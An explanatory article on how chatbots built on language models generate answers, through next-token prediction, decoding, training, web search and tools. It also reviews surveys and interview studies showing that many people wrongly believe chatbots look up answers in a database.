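# What the public understands about how language models work, and whether users want to know

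## What happens when a chatbot answers, and what could a user want to know about it?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It is the core of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which answers a person's typed questions in ordinary prose. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Researchers who study how people use computers call a person's understanding of how a system works, right or wrong, a mental model. They now use surveys and interviews to learn what mental models people have of chatbots, and whether they want to understand chatbots better.

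The reasons for wanting to know how a chatbot works are partly practical. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, a research agenda from Microsoft, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) argued that people with a flawed understanding of a language model may rely on it too much or too little, use it unsafely or expose private information. They count a system as transparent when the people concerned can form an appropriate understanding of what it can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control its output. Judging whether a user has this understanding requires an account of what happens when a chatbot answers.

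### From the typed question to the first word

When someone types "Which medicines should not be taken with ibuprofen?" into a chatbot, the chatbot's software puts the question at the end of a longer text, which it sends to the language model. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that runs the chatbot and is usually hidden from users. Next are any earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, notes saved from past chats. The software splits all of this into tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A common word like "with" is usually one token, while "ibuprofen" may take two or three.

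The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the tokens so far are x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the output is the distribution P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the chance of each possible next token given everything before it. Suppose the answer so far is "Do not combine ibuprofen with" and, for simplicity, that there are only three possible continuations: "other" (as in "other anti-inflammatory painkillers") at 0.5, "aspirin" at 0.3 and "warfarin", a blood thinner, at 0.2. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. This loop is called next-token prediction, and a 300-word answer takes several hundred repetitions.

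The rule for picking a token is a setting separate from the model. The psychologist Lin (2026) calls it the decoding policy in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. In temperature sampling, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then draws a token at random using these new probabilities. At a temperature T of 0.5, the three numbers above become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the most likely token is picked more often. At T = 1 they don't change. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get lists in a different order, or lists that differ by one drug. OpenAI tells users about this randomness in its help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

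### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in existing text. OpenAI's example is "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". If the original text has "right" there, the training program computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to "right". The penalty is about 0.5 when p is 0.6, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. According to OpenAI, this process covers trillions of words and can take a supercomputer months. The text comes from public web pages, partner companies, users, hired trainers and, increasingly, other models' output.

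OpenAI also tells users that its models keep no copies of their training data. This is a fair description of how the models store information, since the weights contain no file of documents. But it oversimplifies a little what the models can output, because they can reproduce snippets of their training text, as Lin points out, especially boilerplate and famous passages. Pretraining on the many pages about ibuprofen and blood thinners mostly leaves many small changes to the weights, which together make "warfarin" a likely word at the right place in a sentence.

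A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the ibuprofen question, it might produce four more questions, as a page of frequently asked questions would. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on the preferences of human raters, which serve as a reward signal. Lin stresses that both procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A chatbot's polite, careful manner therefore comes partly from the model itself and partly from the system prompt and the decoding policy.

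After training, the developers freeze the weights, so an ordinary chat does not change them. But a company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later model.

### Search, tools and intermediate text

In the steps described so far, the answer about ibuprofen would draw only on the weights and the typed text. Many chatbots in 2026 also use other sources. ChatGPT, for example, may search the web without being asked when a question would benefit from current information. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system rewrites the user's question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send narrower queries after the first results arrive. If the user has switched on the memory feature, the queries can also include saved facts about the user. For the ibuprofen question, a first query might be "ibuprofen drug interactions", and a second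 might name a particular drug. The software adds the retrieved text, such as a page from a health service, to the model's input, and next-token prediction continues from there. The answer may include citations. OpenAI warns that these can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

A search is one example of a tool call. The model produces tokens in a format that the surrounding software treats as a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. Models use calculators, databases and file-editing programs the same way.

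The model may also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. Some products show users the trace in full or in summary. For the ibuprofen question, a trace might contain a list of drug classes, a remark that the user has not mentioned any illness, and a decision to search. The model generates the trace in the same loop as the answer, and each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the trace can change the answer. Whether the trace also accurately describes how the model arrived at the answer is much disputed.

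### Why "it predicts the next word" is true but incomplete

Every step in this process that involves the language model is next-token prediction, including writing the search queries and the reasoning trace. People are mistaken, however, when they take "next-token prediction" as a description of the whole chatbot. To correct this, Lin proposes a "minimal working model", a description just detailed enough to separate things that people often confuse, and uses it to clear up six misconceptions about these systems. The model rests on four distinctions.

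In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, but the product people use has had further training and comes with tools. Lin cites a test of questions about genetics on which GeneGPT, a system that connects an older OpenAI model to public gene databases, scored 0.83, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The models in that comparison are now old, but the distinction between the model's pretraining and the deployed system still applies. Access to a database changed what the system could do, even though the model inside it still predicted tokens.

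Another distinction is between the distribution a model has learned and the sample a user sees. A single answer about ibuprofen is one sample, drawn under one decoding policy and one system prompt. A bland or repetitive answer may reflect that policy and prompt more than anything fixed in the model.

Lin also distinguishes three places where information can be stored, all of which people call "memory". Parametric memory is the information stored in the model's weights during training. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation so far and any retrieved pages, and it lasts only as long as the software keeps supplying that text. External memory is whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs or a user profile. For example, when a chatbot warns a user who takes warfarin against ibuprofen, the information that the drugs are risky together may come from the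 weights or from a page retrieved seconds earlier, and the information that the user takes warfarin may come from a note the product saved in March.

The remaining distinction, between competence at tasks and agency, differs from the others because it rests on a disputed philosophical position. Lin holds that current models can use information appropriately across many tasks yet lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness. A reader can accept the rest of the minimal model without accepting this view.

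Companies do not always explain these parts of the process together. OpenAI's article on how ChatGPT works describes it as generating a response by predicting the next most likely word, one at a time. Another help page explains how search results get into an answer.

### Five things a user might want to know

A user who wonders how the chatbot arrived at the list of medicines could want to know any of five things: how such systems work in general, why it gave this particular answer, where the information came from, what instructions the company gave it, or how likely the answer is to be wrong. Each question requires different evidence, and a person can know the answer to one without knowing the others.

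General knowledge of how the systems work covers tokens, training and tools. A person can learn it once and apply it to every answer. Liao and Wortman Vaughan also distinguish functional understanding, which concerns what a system can do, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns the parts and processes that make it work. Many people have a good sense of which tasks a chatbot handles well without knowing what a token is. Neither kind of understanding is enough to determine whether the ibuprofen list has left out a drug.

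A user may want to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer, which is a question about a single run of the model. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several kinds of explanation. One method deletes or masks words in the input, measures how much the output changes, and highlights the words that mattered most. Another has a model write its reasons in plain prose, and a reasoning trace can serve the same purpose. Sun judges explanations by whether they make sense to a reader (plausibility), help the reader reach a goal (utility) and match what produced the answer (faithfulness). The explanation "ibuprofen and warfarin both raise the risk of bleeding" is medically correct and plausible, and it gives a reason to believe the answer. It is faithful only if that connection played a part in the computation, which a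 reader cannot tell from the sentence.

Even the people who build a language model mostly cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. They can describe the training procedure and reproduce every multiplication, but the arithmetic involves billions of weights and does not show the reasons for an answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". A month earlier, Anthropic had published a method for tracing the computation inside Claude. Even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and the results took a few hours of human effort to interpret. Later work has gone deeper on much smaller models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a language model into simple pieces and looked for the few that each output needs.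 They tested the result by switching off the other pieces, including in combinations chosen to do the most damage. They used this method to study how the model chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and how it closes a bracket, and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing weights by hand. Their model had 67 million weights, while commercial models had reached hundreds of billions by 2023. Nobody can yet give a complete account of why a current chatbot produced a particular list of drug interactions.

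A user might want to know where the information in an answer came from. With web search on, the user can partly find out by opening the pages. When the answer comes from the weights alone, there is no page to cite, only the whole body of training text, and disclosure about that text is necessarily general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, for instance, gives kinds of sources and a scale of trillions of tokens. A user can learn from it that public data went into the model, but this is little help in checking a specific claim, such as one about aspirin.

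The company's instructions can shape an answer without adding facts to it. In its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic asks for brief disclaimers, a high-level summary unless the person requests more depth, and accurate medical terminology where relevant. These instructions can affect how long the ibuprofen list is and how many warnings come with it. But the published text is only part of what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one core version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions used with search turned on. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude about this, and it described further blocks of instructions for search, citations, memory and other tools. A chatbot's description of its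 own input is weak evidence by itself, but what Claude said about search is consistent with Anthropic's account.

Even a complete system prompt would leave out some of the company's influence. Lin recounts that the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, censors political topics partly through the trained weights and partly through filters on the company's servers, which can interrupt or overwrite a response. Some users may prefer not to see such details. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, describes both a wish to know whether answers favour speed, depth or accuracy and a worry that more disclosure might lower one's confidence in the system.

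A person about to take a tablet perhaps most needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. This matters for appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The likelihood of error cannot be read directly from the probabilities inside the model. A probability of 0.2 for "warfarin" is the chance that this word comes next. A true statement can start with an unlikely word, and likely words can form a false statement. Developers can add a separate confidence indicator, but users may not agree on what it means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted "confidence" in many different ways. One said that high confidence would not be enough for a question about their health and that they would want 100%. Participants considered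 high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure, but found low confidence in a right answer merely confusing.

People value these kinds of knowledge differently when they have to choose. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026, 250 of them ordinary users of generative AI. The researchers recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the sample does not represent the wider population. They gave the ordinary users a scenario with a health question and asked which three features would be most useful. Of these users, 74% chose sources, 66% an explanation, 44% a statement of what the system should and should not be used for, 39% an indication of confidence, 22% information about training data, and 9% the system prompt (the company's instructions to the chatbot). Because people could choose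 only three features, those who left out the system prompt may still have been interested in it. The item on explanations could mean either a general account of the system or the reasons for one answer, so the survey does not show which of the two people wanted.

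## How many people know how a chatbot produces its answers?

Fewer than a third of Americans chose the right description of what a chatbot does with a question when a survey offered them four. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults through a web panel in August 2025. They weighted the answers to represent the adult population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of the respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one.

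The pollsters asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. Of the respondents, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 28% chose the correct answer, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

The institute mainly analysed attitudes to AI, but it published the full data. The education researcher Mishra (2026) used the data in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what the respondents knew. Most of them (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, while about 5% each thought that it mainly plays video games, controls robots or manages spreadsheets.

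Far fewer, 39%, knew that a chatbot learns to write by reading huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This last answer is wrong about pretraining but partly true of post-training, when developers do use example answers written by people. College graduates and frequent users did better on this question, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

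Respondents did better on a question about errors. Asked what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate", 51% knew that it makes things up, while 21% thought that it creates images in its mind and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it. So more people know that chatbots invent things than know how they produce text. People can learn about the errors from experience or the news without learning what causes them.

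Regular chatbot users were not noticeably better at identifying how chatbots produce answers. Among them, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means (49% compared with 52%). Modest differences in either direction are still possible in both comparisons, because the margin of error for regular users is nearly six points if they are the 30% (about 690 people) who use chatbots at least sometimes.

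### How much of the 28% is guesswork?

A respondent who knows nothing about chatbots can still choose the right answer. With four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which is close to 28%. Let k be the share of people who know the answer, and suppose that everyone else guesses evenly among the four options. The share of correct answers, c, is then

c = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4c − 1)/3.

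If c is 0.28, k is 0.04. On this assumption, 4% of US adults know how a chatbot answers a question, and the other 24% who answered correctly guessed. Varying c within the poll's margin of error gives a k between zero and about 8%.

The wrong answers do not fit the assumption that people who did not know the answer guessed evenly. If 96% of people had guessed evenly, about 24% of respondents would have chosen each wrong option. Instead, 45% chose the database, 21% the script and 6% the human writer, and these differences are much too large to be sampling error. Many people who did not know the answer found a database plausible, but few could believe that a person was typing the replies.

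Other assumptions also fit the numbers but give quite different estimates. Suppose some people hold a definite view, right or wrong, and choose the matching option, while the rest guess evenly among all four. Only 6% chose the human writer, so guessers can account for at most 6% of respondents on each option, or 24% in total. In that case, at least 22% knew the right answer and at least 39% believed the database explanation. But if the guessers first rule out the human writer and then choose evenly among the other three options, they can account for up to 21% of respondents on each, because 21% chose the script. As few as 7% may then have known the right answer. The true share could be anywhere from 7% to 28% on the poll's figures alone.

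Pollsters can reduce guessing by letting people say that they don't know. The Searchlight question seems to have had no such option, since its four answers add up to 100%. In May 2023, Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, asked a representative sample of 5,101 US adults a very similar quiz question and told them to select "Not sure" if they did not know. The wording and results are in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 127 Internet Topline* (2023).

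| Answer chosen | May 2023, 5,101 US adults | August 2025, 2,301 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Uses learned word patterns (correct) | 32% | 28% |
| Looks the answer up | 9% (searches the internet and summarises the top results) | 45% (finds the exact answer in a database) |
| Uses prewritten responses | 4% | 21% |
| Another wrong answer | 3% (random sentences that reuse keywords from the question) | 6% (a person writes each answer) |
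| Not sure | 53% | Not offered |

More than half of Pew's respondents chose "Not sure", a higher share than for any other question in the quiz, which also covered passwords, website cookies and privacy law. Only 16% chose a wrong answer, about 5% for each wrong option. If another 5% or so guessed the correct answer, about 27% of adults knew it in 2023. This estimate is more reliable than any from the Searchlight poll because it corrects for far fewer guesses.

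The correct answer got a similar share in both surveys, but the wrong answers grew from 16% to 72%. This is probably because many people who would have chosen "Not sure" in 2023 had to pick something in 2025, and the database seemed the most reasonable choice. Belief in prewritten scripts is very unlikely to have become five times as common in two years. Differences in wording will also have played a part. The Searchlight option described the chatbot as "guessing", which may have put off some people who understood the process. It is therefore risky to say that 45% of Americans believe that chatbots work from a database. Some of them surely do, but others were picking the most plausible of four unfamiliar descriptions. Interview studies, in which people explain the process in their own words, are a better guide to how they think it works.

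The two surveys give no sign that knowledge grew between 2023 and 2025, although many more people had started using chatbots by then.

### Is "looking it up" still a wrong answer?

Pew counted the answer about searching the internet as wrong in 2023, but in 2026 it is a fair short description of how chatbots produce many of their answers. It is correct, for example, when ChatGPT answers the ibuprofen question from search results rather than from its weights alone.

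The database option in the Searchlight poll is harder to defend because it describes the chatbot as finding the exact answer. A chatbot that searches the web still writes its answer instead of finding one ready-made. Medienanstalt NRW, a German media regulator, draws this distinction in *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), its study of how people use chatbots to look for political information. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot with web search gives a single answer compiled from the pages it retrieves, which can still contain errors. In the ibuprofen example, the chatbot could retrieve a complete list from a health service and leave out a drug when summarising it. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up verified facts will trust the answers too much. That worry still applies to chatbots that search, although the poll did not test whether the belief has this effect.

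Even so, people who chose the database may still have known something about what chatbots do. ChatGPT could already search the web in August 2025, and some systems query databases, as GeneGPT does for genetics. Many people also encounter AI-written text mainly when looking something up. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in the Pew report *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. Someone with this experience might reasonably answer that the system searches first and then writes, but the poll didn't offer that option.

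A better question would specify whether web search is on, and would ask separately where the information in an answer comes from and how the chatbot produces the wording. With the present wording, 45% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of people who think a chatbot simply retrieves existing answers.

### A longer test for students

One multiple-choice question can measure only a little of what people know. *GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) tested 568 US undergraduates with 14 questions on how language models generate text and code, what a prompt is, why a model gets a multiplication wrong, and whether outside researchers can inspect the training data of a commercial chatbot. The students took the test in March and May 2024. They came from two courses at a large public university and from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Computer science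 students made up 44% of the sample, a far larger share than in the student population.

The researchers also allowed for guessing, with a more flexible method than the calculation above. In their scoring model, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the student's knowledge, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates students who know more from those who know less. The guessing parameter γ is the chance that a student with very little knowledge gets the question right. If γ is 0.25, a student whose knowledge matches the difficulty (θ = b) has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63, probability of answering correctly. The researchers estimated γ separately for each question, so a question with three implausible wrong answers could have a higher value than one with three tempting ones.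 This model fitted the data better than two simpler models without guessing on most of their measures, but the simplest model did best on a measure that penalises complexity more heavily.

Most of the students showed modest knowledge. The researchers used a program to sort them into three groups with similar answers. One group, with 28% of the students, typically said that a language model answers a question by searching the data available to it, and searches a database for code that matches a problem. Its members also tended to think that a model multiplies numbers step by step like a person and makes mistakes along the way. So the belief that chatbots look up their answers is also found among students, many of whom use chatbots every week. The 28% is only a rough estimate of how many students believe this, because not everyone in the group chose those answers, and the group's size depends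 on the researchers' decision to use three groups.

Students who used chatbots more often scored slightly higher, by about 0.10 standard deviations for each step on the frequency scale. Computer science students from the university's artificial intelligence course scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than comparable students, although the course had not covered language models. Non-native speakers of English scored about 0.28 standard deviations lower than native speakers.

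In another part of the test, students rated how likely a chatbot was to do each of 17 tasks correctly. Rismanchian and colleagues compared these ratings with how three popular chatbots performed on the same tasks. Students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. For example, 84% thought it very likely that a chatbot could name five words that each contain two a's, which the chatbots of early 2024 often failed to do. Of those who used the free version of ChatGPT, 44% thought it could probably name the winner of that year's Super Bowl, although it had no internet access and its training data ended in 2023. That expectation would be reasonable for a chatbot that searches the web, so this part of the test has become outdated faster than the questions about how models work.

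For each additional unit in a student's knowledge score, the share of tasks on which they overestimated the chatbots was about six percentage points lower. But among students with the same knowledge score, frequent users overestimated the chatbots slightly more than others did. Since the researchers tested everyone only once, they could not tell whether learning how chatbots work had made students more realistic.

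### Seven countries in 2023

Tests outside the United States are scarcer. *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search* (Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in July and August 2023. Each country's sample matched its online or general population in age, gender and education. The researchers chose the countries through professional contacts, so the combined results do not represent the world as a whole.

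Respondents judged nine statements about AI as true or false, or said that they did not know. Six statements were about how AI works, including generative AI that produces text, and three were about the quality of the information it gives. On average, respondents got 3.5 of the six right and 1.5 of the three. Guessing true or false at random would give averages of 3 and 1.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, because many chose "I don't know", which earned no points, while a guess would have earned half a point on average. Still, it shows that getting more than half the answers right means little on a true-or-false test.

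People who know more about how AI works don't necessarily know more about its limits. Among people who did not use ChatGPT regularly, the Taiwanese had the highest average score on how AI works (4.0 out of 6, against 3.2 in the United States and Australia) but the lowest on the quality of its information (0.8 out of 3, against a high of 1.9 in Germany). Across all seven countries, people's scores on the two sets of statements were only weakly correlated (0.20). The Searchlight respondents showed a similar split two years later, when about half knew about hallucination but far fewer chose word prediction as the way chatbots produce answers.

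In these countries, unlike in the Searchlight poll, users knew more than other people. Regular ChatGPT users who used it to search for scientific information averaged 4.1 out of 6 on how AI works, while people who did not use it regularly averaged 3.4. The two groups scored the same on the quality of information. Only 13% of the sample used ChatGPT regularly in 2023, and those who used it for science were younger, better educated and more often male than the rest. Early users may have known more because people interested in technology tried ChatGPT first. That difference would shrink as other people started using it, which would fit the later American result, but this is a guess because the two surveys asked different questions.

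### Hearing about AI, feeling confident and knowing how it works

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried et al., 2026) reports results from Pew's February 2026 survey of a representative sample of 5,119 US adults. Of these adults, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard a little. For chatbots, 44% had heard a lot, up from 28% in August 2024. When asked about their ability to use chatbots, 18% of adults were extremely or very confident, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% were not too confident or not at all confident. The remaining 51% did not use chatbots, so more than a third of users were extremely or very confident.

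The 28% who picked word prediction and the 44% who had heard a lot about chatbots were different people, asked different questions six months apart, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure overconfidence. Someone can read about chatbots every week, in stories about jobs, schools and lawsuits, and never come across an explanation of next-token prediction. Confidence in using a chatbot mostly reflects what Liao and Wortman Vaughan call functional understanding. A person may know very well which tasks a chatbot is good at and still think it looks up its answers in a database. To find out whether people overrate their knowledge, researchers would have to ask the same respondents how well they think they understand the process and then test them on it. In June 2025, Pew asked how important people think it is to understand AI, which is a separate matter.

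An older survey shows how loosely people use the word "understand". In 2023, Northeastern University asked 1,001 US adults online whether, based on media reports, they understood how AI works. About 17% strongly agreed and 51% somewhat agreed. But only 30% agreed that they knew the sources of the data used to build and train AI, and most could not name the latest version of ChatGPT. So at least 37% said they understood how AI works but did not say they knew where its data came from. Only 31% of respondents had used a text generator such as ChatGPT at the time, so the survey's percentages are no guide to opinion now.

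Groups that report more familiarity and confidence with chatbots do not always score higher when tested on them. In Pew's 2026 survey, 48% of men and 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots, and 22% of men and 15% of women were highly confident in using them. Rismanchian and colleagues tested undergraduates and found that women scored 0.29 higher than men with similar majors and habits of use. The students were not a representative sample, so this does not show that women in general know more about chatbots, but it makes men's greater confidence in national surveys weak evidence that men know more.

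## What do users think is happening instead?

To decide what to ask a chatbot and how much of its answer to believe, people need some idea of what it does, even if they have never heard of next-token prediction. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. Lin stresses that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who holds it, so an engineer can have a folk theory too. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) describes focus groups with laypeople, who had pieced together their folk theories from terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", from using chatbots, and from comparisons with familiar objects.

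Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, asked people to draw how a chatbot answers, rather than offering them ready-made descriptions as the polls did. They interviewed 19 people by video in July and August 2023, recruiting them through Prolific and their own contacts. Most used a chatbot at least once a week, and nine had a technical background. Because the study was about privacy, the researchers asked participants to draw what happens to the text they type and to explain the drawing aloud. They described how the system really works only afterwards.

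### Magic, super searcher, stochastic parrot

The drawings showed three pictures of how ChatGPT produces an answer, and the researchers matched 18 of the 19 participants to one of them.

Four participants treated the process as magic. They described a message going to a language model or a database and an answer coming back, with almost nothing in between. One said she had never thought about it. They said little that was false and didn't pretend to know more than they did, but their account leaves out training, so it gives no way to predict when an answer will be poor. A person who thinks this way can only go by past experience, and a run of good answers about common painkillers may lead them to trust an answer about a rare drug just as much.

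Eight participants saw ChatGPT as a super searcher. They thought it picks keywords out of the question, searches the internet or a database, and combines what it finds. One expected fixed rules to match the keywords to data, and another assumed people helped write the replies. Much of the information does come from the internet, and their description roughly fits a chatbot with web search switched on. But only one of the eight used a chatbot that searched the web in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chat. The other seven used the free version of ChatGPT.

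Thinking of a language model as a super searcher encourages people to expect checked facts, which was Mishra's worry about the database answer in the poll. It also makes invented references hard to understand, since a search can return a bad page but not one that doesn't exist.

The remaining six described what the researchers call a stochastic parrot, a phrase from an earlier critique of language models. They understood that a single trained model generates the answer word by word, partly at random, from the user's text and the words already generated. This process, next-token prediction, was a good description of ChatGPT without tools. But someone who knows only this may assume that a chatbot can never look anything up or use a calculator, and may dismiss a correct, well-sourced answer as a lucky guess.

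All six had technical backgrounds. None of the ten participants without one gave this description, but ten people are too few to show that this understanding is rare among non-technical users. If a quarter of non-technical users understood the process this well, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), and this sample was not random.

Participants also disagreed about what happens to their text later. Eight thought the company uses conversations only to judge which answers were good. Ten thought the text becomes training data, and two of them thought it trains a personal model that nobody else uses. Judging answers resembles the part of post-training that uses human preferences, but this idea led some people to overlook the risk that a model can memorise details from the conversations it trains on. One participant, for example, could not see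 how a zip code in her message could ever affect a later answer. Even one of the six who described word-by-word generation held this view, so a person can understand how a chatbot answers and still misjudge what happens to the conversation.

### The database picture is older than today's chatbots

People already believed that AI systems look things up when few had used a chatbot built on a language model. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 35 visitors to a public science event in Finland in 2022. The survey was about programs that turn a written description into a picture. Twenty-four of the respondents were students, and 12 had tried such a program. The researchers asked them to explain in their own words how it works.

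Thirteen respondents described something like a search engine, and eleven, including some of the same people, thought the program mixes or merges existing images. One imagined "some kind of huge photo library" with a word attached to each picture. Only four clearly distinguished between the program learning from images during training and later applying what it learned to make a new one. These programs generate images from learned patterns, so the belief that they draw on a stored database is as wrong as it is for a chatbot without search. Web search in chatbots cannot have produced the belief in these cases. It more likely comes from years of typing words into a search engine and getting results back.

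The same idea appears in studies of text and code. Many of the future physics teachers in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024) called ChatGPT a database while working on other tasks, without being asked how it works. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports interviews with students who had written prompts for a code-writing model called Charlie and were asked how it worked. Forty-six thought Charlie relied on keywords, and 16 of them said it used the keywords to fetch code from a dictionary or database. Another 17 correctly compared it to ChatGPT.

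Some of these beginners had noticed that their prompts worked better when they used programming terms, and took this as a sign that the model was looking up keywords. But a model trained on text written by programmers would also respond better to those terms, without looking anything up. Because both explanations predict the same result, more practice with the system does not correct the wrong one.

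### What programmers expect

Technical knowledge did not guarantee an accurate picture in Zhang and colleagues' study. Of the nine participants with technical backgrounds, two belonged to the magic group and one drew a super searcher. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists who write code described ChatGPT as a search engine, and some used it as a calculator. A scientist who thinks ChatGPT consults a software library's official documentation has little reason to read that documentation. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), seven computer science students who used chatbots to look up concepts also saw them as similar to search engines, though they may have been describing what chatbots are good for rather than how they work.

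O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in what people type. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but could not open web pages, run code, make images or recall earlier conversations. A request for any of these suggests that the user thought the chatbot could do it.

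The researchers drew 500 conversations that contained Python code and excluded 92 that were not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408 (about 12%), at least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception. In 20 conversations the user seemed to expect web access, for instance by pasting a link to a dataset and asking for a program to process it. In 14 the user asked for checks that would require running the program, such as removing every error from it. Seven users wanted an algebraic expression evaluated, four wanted code run, and four referred to an earlier conversation.

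These counts are rough. A person may type an impossible request just to see what happens, and when three other team members relabelled some of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels fell well short of the usual standard. Nobody knows who the users were, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that many were beginners. Whether a request shows a misconception also depends on the product. Many chatbots in 2026 can open a link or run a program, so the same requests would now often be reasonable.

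Prompts rarely reveal mistaken beliefs about the model itself, so O'Brien and colleagues relied on published studies, a workshop with about 45 software engineering researchers, and their own experience to identify them. One of them had watched a developer ask a model why it had suggested certain code, confident that the reply would report the model's actual reasoning. The researchers call this a belief in "native explainability", though a model's explanation can be plausible without being accurate. Another knew a colleague who believed that uploading a data file to a chatbot would stop it from making things up about the data. These are single anecdotes, but someone with a good idea of what a token is could still make either mistake.

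### Six misconceptions, or some errors and some disputes?

Lin's six misconceptions cover more than the interviews do, because Lin drew them from scientific writing, the media and institutions' rules as well as from studies of users. Lin did not measure how common each one is.

| Belief | What is right about it | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token | Judging a whole product by this training goal and ignoring its tools |
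| They give the average of the internet | They learn patterns from a very large body of text | Assuming that bland answers are unavoidable |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every answer as copied text |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the weights, but a product may store notes | Relying on the chatbot to remember, or assuming that the company keeps nothing |
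| Fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) is a removable safety filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Expecting to find an unbiased model underneath |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing at all | They do many tasks well without a human body or a human life | Treating the model as a person, or dismissing what it can do |

Both versions of the belief about memory are wrong, and users can correct them by finding out what a particular product stores. The belief about memorised training data is also wrong as a general account because most answers recombine patterns from many texts. But models do sometimes copy. When one of Zhang and colleagues' participants typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant, it filled in the classmate's school ID.

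The claim that a language model produces the average of the internet is wrong if it means that a model can produce nothing else. Lin's counterexamples include AlphaEvolve, a system that pairs language models with an automatic evaluator and improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems. But Lin also cites evidence that stories written with a model's help resemble each other more than stories written without it, so someone who says that chatbots tend towards the average may be describing their ordinary use quite accurately.

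The belief about a removable filter is partly right for DeepSeek-R1. Independent groups have retrained or edited its weights so that the model answers political questions it used to refuse, while largely keeping its other abilities. Developers can therefore undo some of the effects of fine-tuning. The idea of a "neutral core" is less accurate, because the pretraining text already has its own biases and omissions.

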